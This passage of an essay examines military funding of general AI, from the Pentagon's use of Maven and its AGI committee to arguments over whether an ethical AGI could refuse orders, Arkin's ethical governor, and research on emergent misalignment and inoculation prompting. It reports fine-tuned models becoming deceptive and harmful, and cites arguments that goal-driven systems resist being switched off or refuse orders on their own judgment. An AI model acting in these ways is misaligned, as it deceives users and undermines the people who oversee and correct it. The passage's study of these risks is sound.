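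In the war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. Officers could still have checked every target at that rate, because seven of them working in parallel around the clock could spend ten minutes on each. Whether ten minutes would be enough depends on what information they had and how much they trusted it.

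One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes the last of these, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

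The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public still does not know whether any AI system proposed the school as a target, whether a language model handled information about it, or what the people who approved the strike saw. Answering one of these questions would not necessarily answer the others. Suppose a database listed the school as a military building because it had once been one. An image detector, a language model and a tired analyst could all have repeated the mistake. A language model with more recent material might have caught it, or might have summarised the old entry so fluently that nobody checked it.

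Minab is therefore poor evidence for or against general AI. It is better evidence of a limit of the phrase "a human makes the final decision", which describes who approves a strike and can be true whether that officer spends an hour on the target or ten seconds.

Since the war, outsiders have found it harder to learn who is responsible for Maven. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the programme, and the office's new website listed only its two most senior officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). An anonymous source said that the colonel named as director in the summer had left the post, though such turnover is normal in the military.

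### China and Europe

Other armed forces have also been buying general-purpose models, but less has been published about how they use them. China's army can use capable models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A tender shows that a buyer is interested in a model but doesn't establish that soldiers are using it in the field. Chinese researchers with military links had earlier adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military questions. Adapting a downloaded model requires no contract with its developer, so contract values would greatly understate China's use.

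In Europe, NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters, and the French defence ministry made a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer of language models. France chose Mistral largely to avoid depending on American suppliers. European governments wanted the sort of software their allies and rivals were getting, preferably under their own control. Neither deal suggests that they wanted machines that choose their own aims.

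### A committee to plan for AGI

Congress has gone further than the Pentagon in planning for AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). The idea became law that December as section 1535 of the annual defence act, which renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but still mentioned AGI. In June 2026 the House considered a proposed amendment to the next defence act that would have set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

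U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) makes the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs of the committee, and gives the second-ranking officer of each service a seat. The committee must develop a policy for adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach AGI. It must also forecast which technologies might lead there, from today's language models to chips modelled on the brain, the kind SyNAPSE worked on.

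The committee must also consider how general-purpose AI would affect commanders, how they could keep oversight of mission command when they use it, and how humans could override it. It must study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how the United States might defend itself if they succeed. Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" in the section but left AGI undefined. Perhaps the committee should debate the definition at its first meeting, since one based on breadth would lead to quite different policies from one based on goal-setting.

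The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be made public. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee existed, but they pointed out that the Pentagon doesn't have to announce its creation or its meetings, so it may have been meeting quietly. Even if it started on time, it would have met only three or four times before its report was due. Busy principals might well hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress without addressing the harder disagreements.

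Some members of Congress have tried to keep up the pressure. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, stressing the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days. He wrote that many experts expected AI soon to match or surpass people at various tasks, "including AI research and development itself" (Axios, 2026). In 2017 JASON had told the Pentagon that AGI was a small part of what mattered to it.

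People disagree about how much AGI would change war. Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer who writes on military theory, thinks it could change almost everything. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), he suggests that today's partnership between soldiers and machines may be only a stage. Machines with general intelligence might come to fight at a speed and in ways that people could not follow, leaving human commanders with little to do and possibly making them a liability. If he is right, planning for AGI as a better kind of staff assistant would be a mistake.

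The political scientist Jon Lindsay is much more sceptical that AI will replace people. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement about what matters more valuable because prediction depends on them. Both are scarce in war, because the enemy hides, lies and changes its behaviour, and commanders often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. An army that relied more on AI would therefore need people more, and the enemy would attack its data and its ability to make decisions.

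The main question is whether judgement will stay human. Lindsay and Goldfarb were writing about AI as a tool for prediction. An AGI might also supply much of the judgement, which would weaken their argument considerably. But better judgement would not give a machine a recent photograph of a building if the only one on file was ten years old. On the reported facts, Minab looks like the kind of failure Lindsay would expect. The future Zweibelson describes is still some way beyond anything the Pentagon has bought.

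### The Super Intelligence Office

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, which seemed to signal a complete change of mind. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was now to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

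On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The Pentagon's renamed AI office kept its programmes, contracts and partnerships, and AI regulations did not change. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

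The new term incorporates the U.S. Code's older definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, the office's remit covers machines that pursue aims people have given them. A machine that set its own goals, which Work said nobody in the department wanted, would arguably fall outside the government's definition of super intelligence.

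### Defence budgets and private money

The defence spending described here is large for university research but small for the companies that now build general-purpose models.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, total spent | $1.0 billion | 1983–1993 |
| Four agreements with frontier AI companies, combined ceiling | $0.8 billion | From mid-2025 |
| Pentagon budget plan for autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 2026 financial year |
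| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | July–September 2026 |

Axios cites the autonomy figure from the Pentagon's budget plan, and the revenue figure comes from a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. The rows measure different things, and the older sum would be worth more than twice as much in today's money. Even allowing for both, the differences between the figures are large.

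If Anthropic had received its full $200 million in equal parts over two years, the Pentagon would have paid it $25 million a quarter. That would have been nearly 2% of the company's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and about 0.15% of its quarterly revenue a year later. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $895 billion over multiple years, mostly on computing. By comparison, the Pentagon's entire budget request for 2026 was about $960 billion.

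In 1983 DARPA could write a plan for a whole field and expect universities and companies to follow its money, but no defence ministry could do that for frontier models now. The Pentagon can still matter to a company through its prestige, its access to secret problems and its power to create difficulties for a supplier. But general AI no longer depends on the Pentagon's budget, and companies would keep building broader models even if every army stopped paying to use them.

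The table also shows that the Pentagon planned to spend far more on autonomy than on the agreements for frontier models. The $13.4 billion includes a lot of hardware, such as drones and uncrewed boats, so the gap in software spending alone would be smaller. Most of these machines have a limited set of jobs. A drone boat needs to navigate, avoid collisions and recognise other ships, but it doesn't need general knowledge of subjects such as treaty law.

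### Whether the preference changed

Officials said in 2018 that they wanted narrow AI, but by 2026 they had put general-purpose models on the computers of 3 million people and had orders from Congress to prepare for AGI. I don't think this was mainly a change in preference. DARPA had wanted broad systems since 1983 and had failed to get them. By 2026 the systems had begun to work, and other people had paid for them. JASON's advice to spend modestly on AGI made sense while it was a distant research problem, but JASON gave little guidance on what to do once using a broad model cost less than employing a clerk.

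A second reading is that militaries want systems that can do many kinds of task but don't set their own goals. This fits the documents well. The 1983 plan had people define the objectives, the 2002 call was for systems that accept direction, and section 1535 calls for work on how commanders could override a general system. This reading also removes most of the contradiction between Work's speech and the Pentagon's later purchases, since Work objected to machines that change their goals. But militaries can ask for such systems without anyone knowing how to guarantee this behaviour. An agent that carries out a long task has to choose intermediate aims, so the more work an army delegates, the more aims its agents will pursue that no officer has seen. The models the Pentagon has bought normally pursue the user's goal, but it has no proof that they always will.

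The third possibility is a division of labour, with general models for staff work and narrow ones in weapons. GenAI.mil and the autonomy budget both support this view, and it was probably a good description of the US military in 2025. Maven makes the division harder to maintain. A language model that helps an officer choose a target is doing staff work in the bureaucratic sense, since it neither releases nor flies the missile, but the distinction matters very little to the people in the targeted building. The weapon can remain as narrow as Work wanted while a general model increasingly influences where it goes.

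## The argument that ethical AGI rules out military funding

An AGI that acts rightly and an AGI that does whatever a general orders sound like different machines. Anyone who thinks armies will pay only for the obedient one has a reason to think that military money can't produce the other. In steps, the argument is:

1. An ethical AGI would refuse some orders to harm people.
2. A military funder needs a system that carries out such orders.
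3. A funder gets the kind of system it needs.
4. So military money cannot produce an ethical AGI.

This wording is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have stated the argument so strictly on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists of 2000 to 2005, where people who hoped to build superhuman AI discussed its ethics. When military AI came up on SL4 in March 2001, the disagreement was about engineering. Jimmy Wales imagined a machine gun that timed its shots to hit enemies and miss friends. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Military applications of SI*, replied that soldiers often can't tell friend from enemy at arm's length, and that people would keep pulling the trigger. Neither argued that ethics ruled out accepting military funding.

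Among AGI developers, Peter Voss came closest to making this argument. Voss (2006) wrote that it would make a big difference whether the military or Voss's own company, A2I2, built the first AGI, because an AGI designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people with their daily lives. Voss also thought an AGI without a mind of its own was more frightening than one with a mind of its own, since it would be only as moral as its user. These remarks contain most of the argument, but Voss did not say that military money could never produce a good AGI. The World of Weird Things blog post *so much for the three laws of robotics…* (2009) argues more loosely that defence agencies pay for much of the relevant research and that friendliness is not "their primary concern". That may well have been true, but many useful things have come from funders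 whose primary concern was something else.

### Which orders an ethical AGI would refuse

The argument works only if "such orders" means the same orders in both places. The first premise is just that an ethical AGI would refuse some orders. For there to be a conflict, those must include orders that a military needs someone to carry out, and how many they include depends on what kind of ethics the AGI has.

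Suppose an army at war gives an AGI 1,000 orders in a month. Of these, 700 concern fuel, maps and repairs, 295 are for lawful attacks, and 5 are for attacks that would break the law of war. Officially, the army wants the other 995 carried out.

| What the AGI refuses to do | Orders it refuses | Refused orders that the army wants carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm anyone | 300 | 295 |
| Break the law of war | 5 | 0 |
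| Help a side whose war it thinks unjust | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 995 |
| Obey people with no right to command | 0, unless there is a coup | 0 |

A pacifist AGI would refuse to carry out any attack, so no army would knowingly pay for it as a weapon. An army could still use it to manage fuel supplies and make maps, if its pacifism allowed that.

The second and third rows both come from just-war theory, a philosophical tradition that asks whether a side has a good enough reason to fight and how it may fight. An AGI that judged only how a war is fought would refuse roughly what the law already requires soldiers to refuse, so in principle it wouldn't conflict with a law-abiding army. An AGI that also judged the reason for war might serve in one war and refuse the next. The funder could not know which wars it would refuse when signing the contract, perhaps ten years earlier. Armies do not give their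 soldiers this freedom and would have little reason to give it to a machine.

Ethical AGI and military funding may not conflict if the AGI is under legitimate human control. Such an AGI would refuse a colonel's orders during a coup, but a constitutional government would want it to, so those refusals give that government no reason to withhold funding. The conflict returns if the funder is the junta. Critics who think an ethical agent needs its own conscience would also object that this AGI is well supervised but not ethical.

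The premise about what militaries need is harder to dismiss if the AGI sometimes refuses lawful orders by mistake. Suppose it correctly refuses all 5 unlawful attacks but also wrongly refuses 2% of the 295 lawful ones, about 6. Its commander sees 11 refusals, more than half of them wrong, and soldiers waiting for support may have died because of some of the wrong ones. The commander will probably ask the engineers to make it refuse less. After enough such complaints, an army could end up funding a more obedient machine even if it sincerely wanted one that refuses unlawful orders.

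### Yudkowsky and Reed on soldiers and weapons

Yudkowsky would have liked this argument to succeed, and he wrote the most careful early discussion of it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how one might design a benevolent AI. A year later, he considered whether such an AI could fight, in a reply to Stephen Reed. Reed worked at Cycorp, a Texas company that was encoding common-sense knowledge as logical statements.

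Reed had a practical interest in the question. In a May 2002 post to SL4, Reed (2002) described several Cycorp projects that DARPA was paying for. One made it easier to add knowledge to the company's system, Cyc, and another supplied a vocabulary for finding connections between people and events in texts about terrorism. Cycorp's first product looked for ways an adversary could break into a computer network, and a strategic military facility was already using it. The company's researchers hoped that Cyc might one day become a "seed AI", one that can improve itself, though it had no goal-directed behaviour at the time. Cycorp was thus working towards AGI partly with military money, and nothing on Reed's list required a machine to carry out an order to harm anyone. Much of what militaries pay for is similar, which is a problem for the second premise even before considering the ethics of killing.

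In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) described Reed's position that if people of conscience can become soldiers, obey orders and write weapons software, then a Friendly AI should be able to do the same while it is young. On this view, it could advise a commander or even control a weapon directly. Yudkowsky plainly disliked this conclusion. He said he did not intend to build military AI himself and would have felt more comfortable calling it too dangerous to try. But he could find nothing in his theory to support the "obvious intuition" that AIs should stay out of combat.

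In that theory, a young AI relies on its programmers' moral reasoning until it can correct it. If the programmers sincerely but wrongly believe that a war is just, the AI fights, recognizes the mistake when it matures, and gets over it. Yudkowsky also considered a researcher who tells the AI that the war is unjust but that it should fight anyway, because fighting keeps the funding coming and the AI will one day save more lives than it took. A person who agreed to this would probably suffer morally. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be alien enough not to, but whether combat training damages an AI's ethics is a question for experiment as much as for theory.

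He allowed that someone could still object to the researchers, by arguing that a person attempting this sort of ethical juggling would break down morally, or that nobody who tried it should be trusted to develop an AI. But neither would be an objection to putting the AI in combat.

Yudkowsky did fear that a military would not let the AI mature morally. He compared it with a commercial case that he admitted was contrived. In it, his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, sells small AIs that choose which advertisements to show people, and a customer complains that one of them refuses to place cigarette advertisements. The institute would refund the money and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI would have found an error in its programmers' morals and acted on the correction. He suspected that a military project would instead overrule an AI that refused to fight a certain war.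 The officers would probably explain why the war was justified, and if they didn't believe their own explanation, giving it could cripple the parts of the AI that repair moral mistakes. If the AI saw through the explanation and still refused, the researchers might alter it directly to make it comply. He wrote that this would definitely break the development of Friendliness.

This is why Yudkowsky thought that Friendly AI was compatible with building a soldier of conscience, who would rather die than fight for the wrong side, but incompatible with building a weapon. The difference is whether the AI's owners accept that it may one day refuse, whatever its job is. An AI that aims artillery counts as a soldier if they accept this, and even an AI that places advertisements is only a tool if they don't.

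He therefore seems to have accepted the first premise, at least for an AI that has grown up, but he left the second open. He asked whether a soldier of conscience was the kind of thing a DARPA grant specifies, and whether anyone could explain it to a general. As an outsider he didn't know, but if somebody familiar with the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with money meant for a weapons system. This conditional advice is much weaker than the claim that ethical AGI rules out military funding.

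A Pentagon official has since said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the chain of command and not within the software. As an answer to his question, that sounds closer to no than to yes. It is not quite a refusal, since an army could hold its officers responsible and still let the software object.

Yudkowsky's other condition was that the researchers be free to tell the AI the truth as they see it. Classified work makes this difficult. A researcher can keep a secret from an AI without lying to it, but military projects sometimes need cover stories, and the researcher may not know which official explanations are true.

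### Two copies on opposing sides

To show how a mind differs from a tool, Yudkowsky imagined two armies using copies of one Friendly AI against each other. He strongly suspected that if the copies could talk, at least one would stop fighting. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's work on why sufficiently rational agents cannot agree to disagree. The post does not explain the reasoning, but a small example with invented numbers illustrates it.

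In a simple example, the armies are North and South, and exactly one of them is in the right. Each copy starts out 50% confident in each side, and fights only if its confidence in its own side is above 50%. North's copy then sees evidence that is four times as likely if North is right as if South is, which makes it 80% confident in North. South's copy sees separate evidence that is three times as likely if South is right as if North is, which makes it 75% confident in South, so both copies fight.

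When the copies talk, each combines the two pieces of evidence:

odds that North is right = 1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, or about 57%

Both copies now think that North is probably right, so South's copy stops. With other evidence, North's copy might have stopped instead. If each copy required 70% confidence that its side was right before killing anyone, both would stop. They can't both carry on, because their confidence in the two sides must add up to 100%, and only one side can have more than half.

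The copies wouldn't even need to share secret intelligence. Each could announce its percentage, and the other, knowing they both started from even odds, could work out how strong the evidence behind it was. The economist Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1976 for agents who start from the same beliefs and whose current opinions are common knowledge.

In a real war, South would be foolish to let its AI trust an enemy AI, since North might have fed its own copy false reports or tampered with what it transmitted. The example also depends on both copies caring about justice in general. If each one instead cares about its own country winning, they can agree on every fact and still keep fighting.

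Payne's simulated nuclear crises were a rough test of this. Each model played one game against itself, and neither copy conceded anything. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because Payne had assigned the models to lead rival powers and they could not pool what they knew about whose cause was better. But it suggests that two copies of a model will not recognise a common purpose just because they are copies.

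A general might find the example alarming. If an army bought Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience, the enemy could, in principle, persuade the soldier to stop fighting by presenting good enough evidence. A rifle, by contrast, works for whoever is holding it, so opposing armies have often carried the same make without it mattering.

### Arkin's ethical governor

A few years after that exchange, the US Army Research Office funded Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to research a machine that would refuse some attacks. The project's final report, Arkin (2009), *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, has a programme code that appears to be the Army's code for basic research.

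Arkin's "ethical governor" is software between the part of a robot that decides what to do and the part that fires. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks every lethal action the robot proposes against prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It also checks the action against obligations in those rules of engagement, which require the robot to attack certain targets. The checks start only once somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and only if there is a military need.

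If D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions under which an attack is forbidden, and O₁ to Oₙ are the conditions under which one is required, then the governor lets an attack go forward only when

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

is true. In words, the robot must be sure enough of the target, no prohibition may apply, and at least one obligation must. A robot with permission to shoot but no duty to do so holds its fire.

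A robot aircraft with orders to attack armoured vehicles in a certain zone might find one parked beside a museum. The software turns the camera's data into true or false statements: the target is a tank, it is inside the zone, it is close to a cultural landmark. Being close to a landmark triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the shot, tells the operator which rule applied, and lets the robot look for another plan. If the tank then drives away from the museum, no prohibition applies but the obligation to attack still does, so the governor checks proportionality, the rule that harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the firing position that would destroy the tank with the least other damage. If that damage is still too much for a target of this value, it tries less powerful weapons, and it doesn't fire if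 none is acceptable.

Arkin argued more broadly that such robots might treat people in war more humanely than soldiers do. He acknowledged that telling a legitimate target from an illegitimate one is hard even for people, but expected robots to become better at it. A robot also has no need to shoot first out of fear for its life.

The design is a counterexample to the idea that militaries never fund systems that can refuse, but a weaker one than it first appears. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which deals with who is answerable before a mission begins, and discusses what happens when an operator overrides the governor. A message would go to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. So an operator can override the governor's refusal but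 has to take responsibility for doing so. Anyone who wants an AGI under legitimate human control may think this is about right, but it bears little resemblance to Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience.

The Army's support for the research also does not show that the Army wanted to use the result. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman in *Communications of the ACM* that researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback", and that one would have to ask the Pentagon about its intentions.

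The governor is also not an AGI. Some readers understandably took it for a plan for one, because *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin, 2008), which sets out the formal design, appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference. The prototype applied a list of explicit logical rules in a simulator. Arkin said in a Robohub interview that the reasoning "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are often so explicit. People also choose the mission. Arkin wrote in a United Nations paper that the robot, like a soldier, must be given something to accomplish and may use lethal force only in support of it. The governor could not conclude that the war was unjust, because it has no rule about wars. Arkin's team also assumed that other engineers would solve the hard problem of identifying the target.

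A fighter pilot raised a different doubt after Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a benevolent AGI, gave an invited talk to an audience that was about half uniformed officers. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) reports the pilot as saying that pilots must memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight, and that the rules change often, so pilots rely a good deal on intuition. The pilot concluded that an AI could not make the right judgements. Goertzel had seen something similar when making a simulation for a military agency, in which soldiers who followed doctrine exactly did not behave much like real ones. But he drew the opposite conclusion, because an AI could remember every rule, which no pilot can, and with enough experience and empathy it might also learn when a rule doesn't fit the case. The governor could store the rules,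 but learning when they don't fit would take something much more like an AGI, which again raises the question of whether it might refuse to take part in the war.

Goertzel's views also count against the claim that builders of ethical AGI rejected military work on principle. He reasoned that if people may kill in extreme circumstances, they may build robots that kill in such circumstances. But he did not have "a great gut feeling" about superintelligent battlebots, and he hoped to see a peaceful AGI first.

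### A call from inside the military

Some people in defence wanted more research of this kind for AGI. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal for the US armed forces. According to the Future of Life Institute's *assorted sunday links 3*, Randy Eshelman was a deputy branch head at US Strategic Command and Douglas Derrick was an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

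They worried that a machine pursuing a simple goal could become an adversary without feeling any hostility. They took this idea from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In one of their examples, a system shuts down a power grid that it regards as spare, although people depend on it. They observed that US Cyber Command concentrated on human attackers and gave little explicit attention to artificial ones. They recommended that the Pentagon set up a working group on such agents and fund basic research into expressing morality in a form machines could use, to "temper goal-driven, autonomous agents with ethics".

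If a defence department had adopted the full proposal, military money would have directly funded work to make AGI ethical. But the word "temper" suggests that ethics was meant as a restraint. Eshelman and Derrick described the danger of a machine that ignores what people want, and did not discuss one that refuses an order because the order is wrong. Military leaders could support using ethics to restrain a runaway system. That use fits the kind of ethical AGI that stays under legitimate control, but it does not resolve the disagreement over conscience.

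### Companies want docile tools too

Yudkowsky himself made what may be the most damaging reply to the four-premise argument, that it applies almost equally well to commercial funding. An ethical AGI would refuse some profitable requests, a company needs a system that carries out profitable requests, and a funder gets what it needs, so no company could build an ethical AGI either. Yudkowsky thought the danger arose wherever developers answer to someone who cares more about another aim than about the Singularity, meaning the arrival of intelligence beyond the human level. That covers most employers, and could cover a charity whose donors had firm views about what the AI ought to say.

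Someone who wants to single out the military can answer that it has much stronger reasons than a business to overrule its AI. If an AI refuses to make a cigarette advertisement, the business has to refund its client, but if an AI refuses to carry out an air strike, the military may lose a platoon. Military work is also often secret, so outsiders can't object when the military overrules its AI. And as Voss pointed out, an AGI built to kill has a different purpose from one built to help with everyday tasks, even if the owners of both want obedience.

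These are good reasons to be more wary of military money than of commercial money, but they don't show that military money makes an ethical AGI impossible while commercial money doesn't. Companies already sell language models that decline some requests, and customers keep buying them, so paying customers evidently don't insist on complete obedience. Whether a military customer will tolerate as much refusal depends partly on the contract.

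### Leaving the field to others

The most common objection to avoiding military work is that somebody else will do it. In *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, Rafal wrote in June 2002 that unless the great powers united politically, rivalry between them would ensure that well-funded military laboratories built superhuman AI. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, from the same month, a supporter of Friendly AI argued that attempts to slow research stop nonprofit and university work first, then commercial work, and military work last, and that they stop liberal democracies before rogue states.

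In 2009, officers told Goertzel they worried that other countries would pull ahead if the United States held back from intelligent battlebots. Goertzel doubted that a treaty would help, because no country would open its robots' software to an enemy's inspectors. It would also be hard to define what the treaty banned. A robot forbidden to make lethal decisions might still be free to drive into a place where shooting was the only sensible thing to do. Eshelman and Derrick also thought it would be a problem for one nation to hold back AI research alone. More recently, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Marine Corps University Press, urges military leaders to see competition over AGI as an existential contest for civilisation rather than another arms race.

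The objection doesn't refute the argument, because even if a less scrupulous team will take the military's money, it may still be true that nobody can build an ethical AGI with it. In that case, a scrupulous researcher who joins the project will not make the result ethical and may only make it arrive sooner.

Invented numbers can illustrate what the choice depends on. Suppose a military project has a 90% chance of producing an AGI without the scrupulous researchers and a 95% chance with them. Suppose also that any AGI it produces has a 5% chance of being ethical without them and a 10% chance with them.

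| | Researchers stay away | Researchers join |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AGI | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Unethical AGI | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| No AGI | 10% | 5% |

On these figures, joining looks worthwhile because it more than doubles the chance of a good result and leaves the chance of a bad one unchanged. If the researchers improved the ethics any less than this, joining would also make a bad result more likely. If the four-premise argument is sound, the chance of an ethical AGI is zero in both columns, and joining only raises the chance of an unethical one from 90% to 95%. The case for joining therefore depends on how much influence a researcher keeps under military funding, and the prospect of being replaced by someone worse doesn't affect that.

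Researchers could also look for money elsewhere, as both Yudkowsky and Goertzel did. In 2009 this seemed unlikely to work, and *World of Weird Things* named DARPA as the funder that could afford to get AI off the ground. Private investors have since funded systems far more general than any DARPA funded, so researchers can now turn down military money without giving up on AGI. But refusing the money does less to prevent military use than it once would have, because an army that funded none of the research can still buy the finished model.

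## Whether training an AI for combat would damage its ethics

An army that buys a finished model may still want to train it further, to teach it the army's procedures and stop it from refusing questions about killing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that his theory gave no reason to think an AI in combat would "get a taste for attacking humans", although many people would expect combat training to make a model worse in general, as they expect killing to coarsen a soldier. He thought there were only two ways to damage the AI permanently. Its makers could tell it things they did not believe themselves, or they could feed bad content or feedback into the parts that correct its errors and let its morals develop.

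Nobody could test this in 2002. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on language models that come close to testing parts of it. The main ones don't involve combat, but several vary what the trainers tell the model about the harmful thing it is learning to do, which is the factor Yudkowsky thought mattered.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning is extra training on a fairly small set of examples after a model's main training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the assistant gave the user code with an unrequested security hole and did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team named the effect emergent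 misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a downloadable model for programmers.

The usually cited misalignment rate for GPT-4o, after it was fine-tuned only to write bad code, is 20% of answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still a lot for such narrow training.

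Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using code and bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After learning to give wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them.

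Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 downloadable models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both very large. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. Stopping early would have avoided the effect in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry might fine-tune a model to refuse less and end up with one that deceives its users, but they did not test that case.

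Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Susceptibility ranged from large to almost nil. It had no clear relation to model size and was lowest in the two newest models. One of those two barely changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design, so it is poor evidence that newer models no longer have the problem. Deception was the behaviour that rose most consistently. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on Betley's eight questions but clearly increased discrimination, which a test office that asked only those questions would have missed.

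These results are evidence against the simplest reading of Yudkowsky, that what an AI does in one job will not affect its character elsewhere. They are weaker evidence against what he wrote, because every insecure-code example shows an assistant betraying the person it is supposed to help without telling them, and he might well have called that bad content.

### The same code for a good reason

Betley's team also trained models on two control sets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant wrote equally insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing examples to students on a security course. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned.

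The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on programming does not cause the damage by itself. The second control is more informative because it kept the harmful answers and changed only the requests. Producing dangerous code evidently corrupted the model only when it had no good reason to do so.

The researchers had invented the security course and its students, so they were telling the model something they did not believe. That is Yudkowsky's first way of damaging an AI, but here it protected the model, so the result only superficially matches his prediction.

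Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a line to the training examples that calls for the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples began with the statement that the model always spoke Spanish, the model learned to use capitals often but still answered in English.

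For insecure code, the line was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and it almost eliminated the spread. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched one that described a model that writes code, without mentioning errors, did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right line makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change as a whole during training. They think the invented security course worked the same way.

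The result fits the strangest case in Yudkowsky's post, in which a researcher admits to the AI that a war is unjust and tells it to fight anyway. Yudkowsky expected no moral after-effects. Here too, the trainers called the behaviour bad and had the model do it regardless. But the line calling it bad worked even when it was untrue. It also worked on examples in which the assistant only professed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those examples had produced misaligned answers too, although nobody would seriously call such tastes malicious. The protection seems to come from an explanation that matches the behaviour. Honest makers would normally supply one, but dishonest makers could too.

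### Cheating in training

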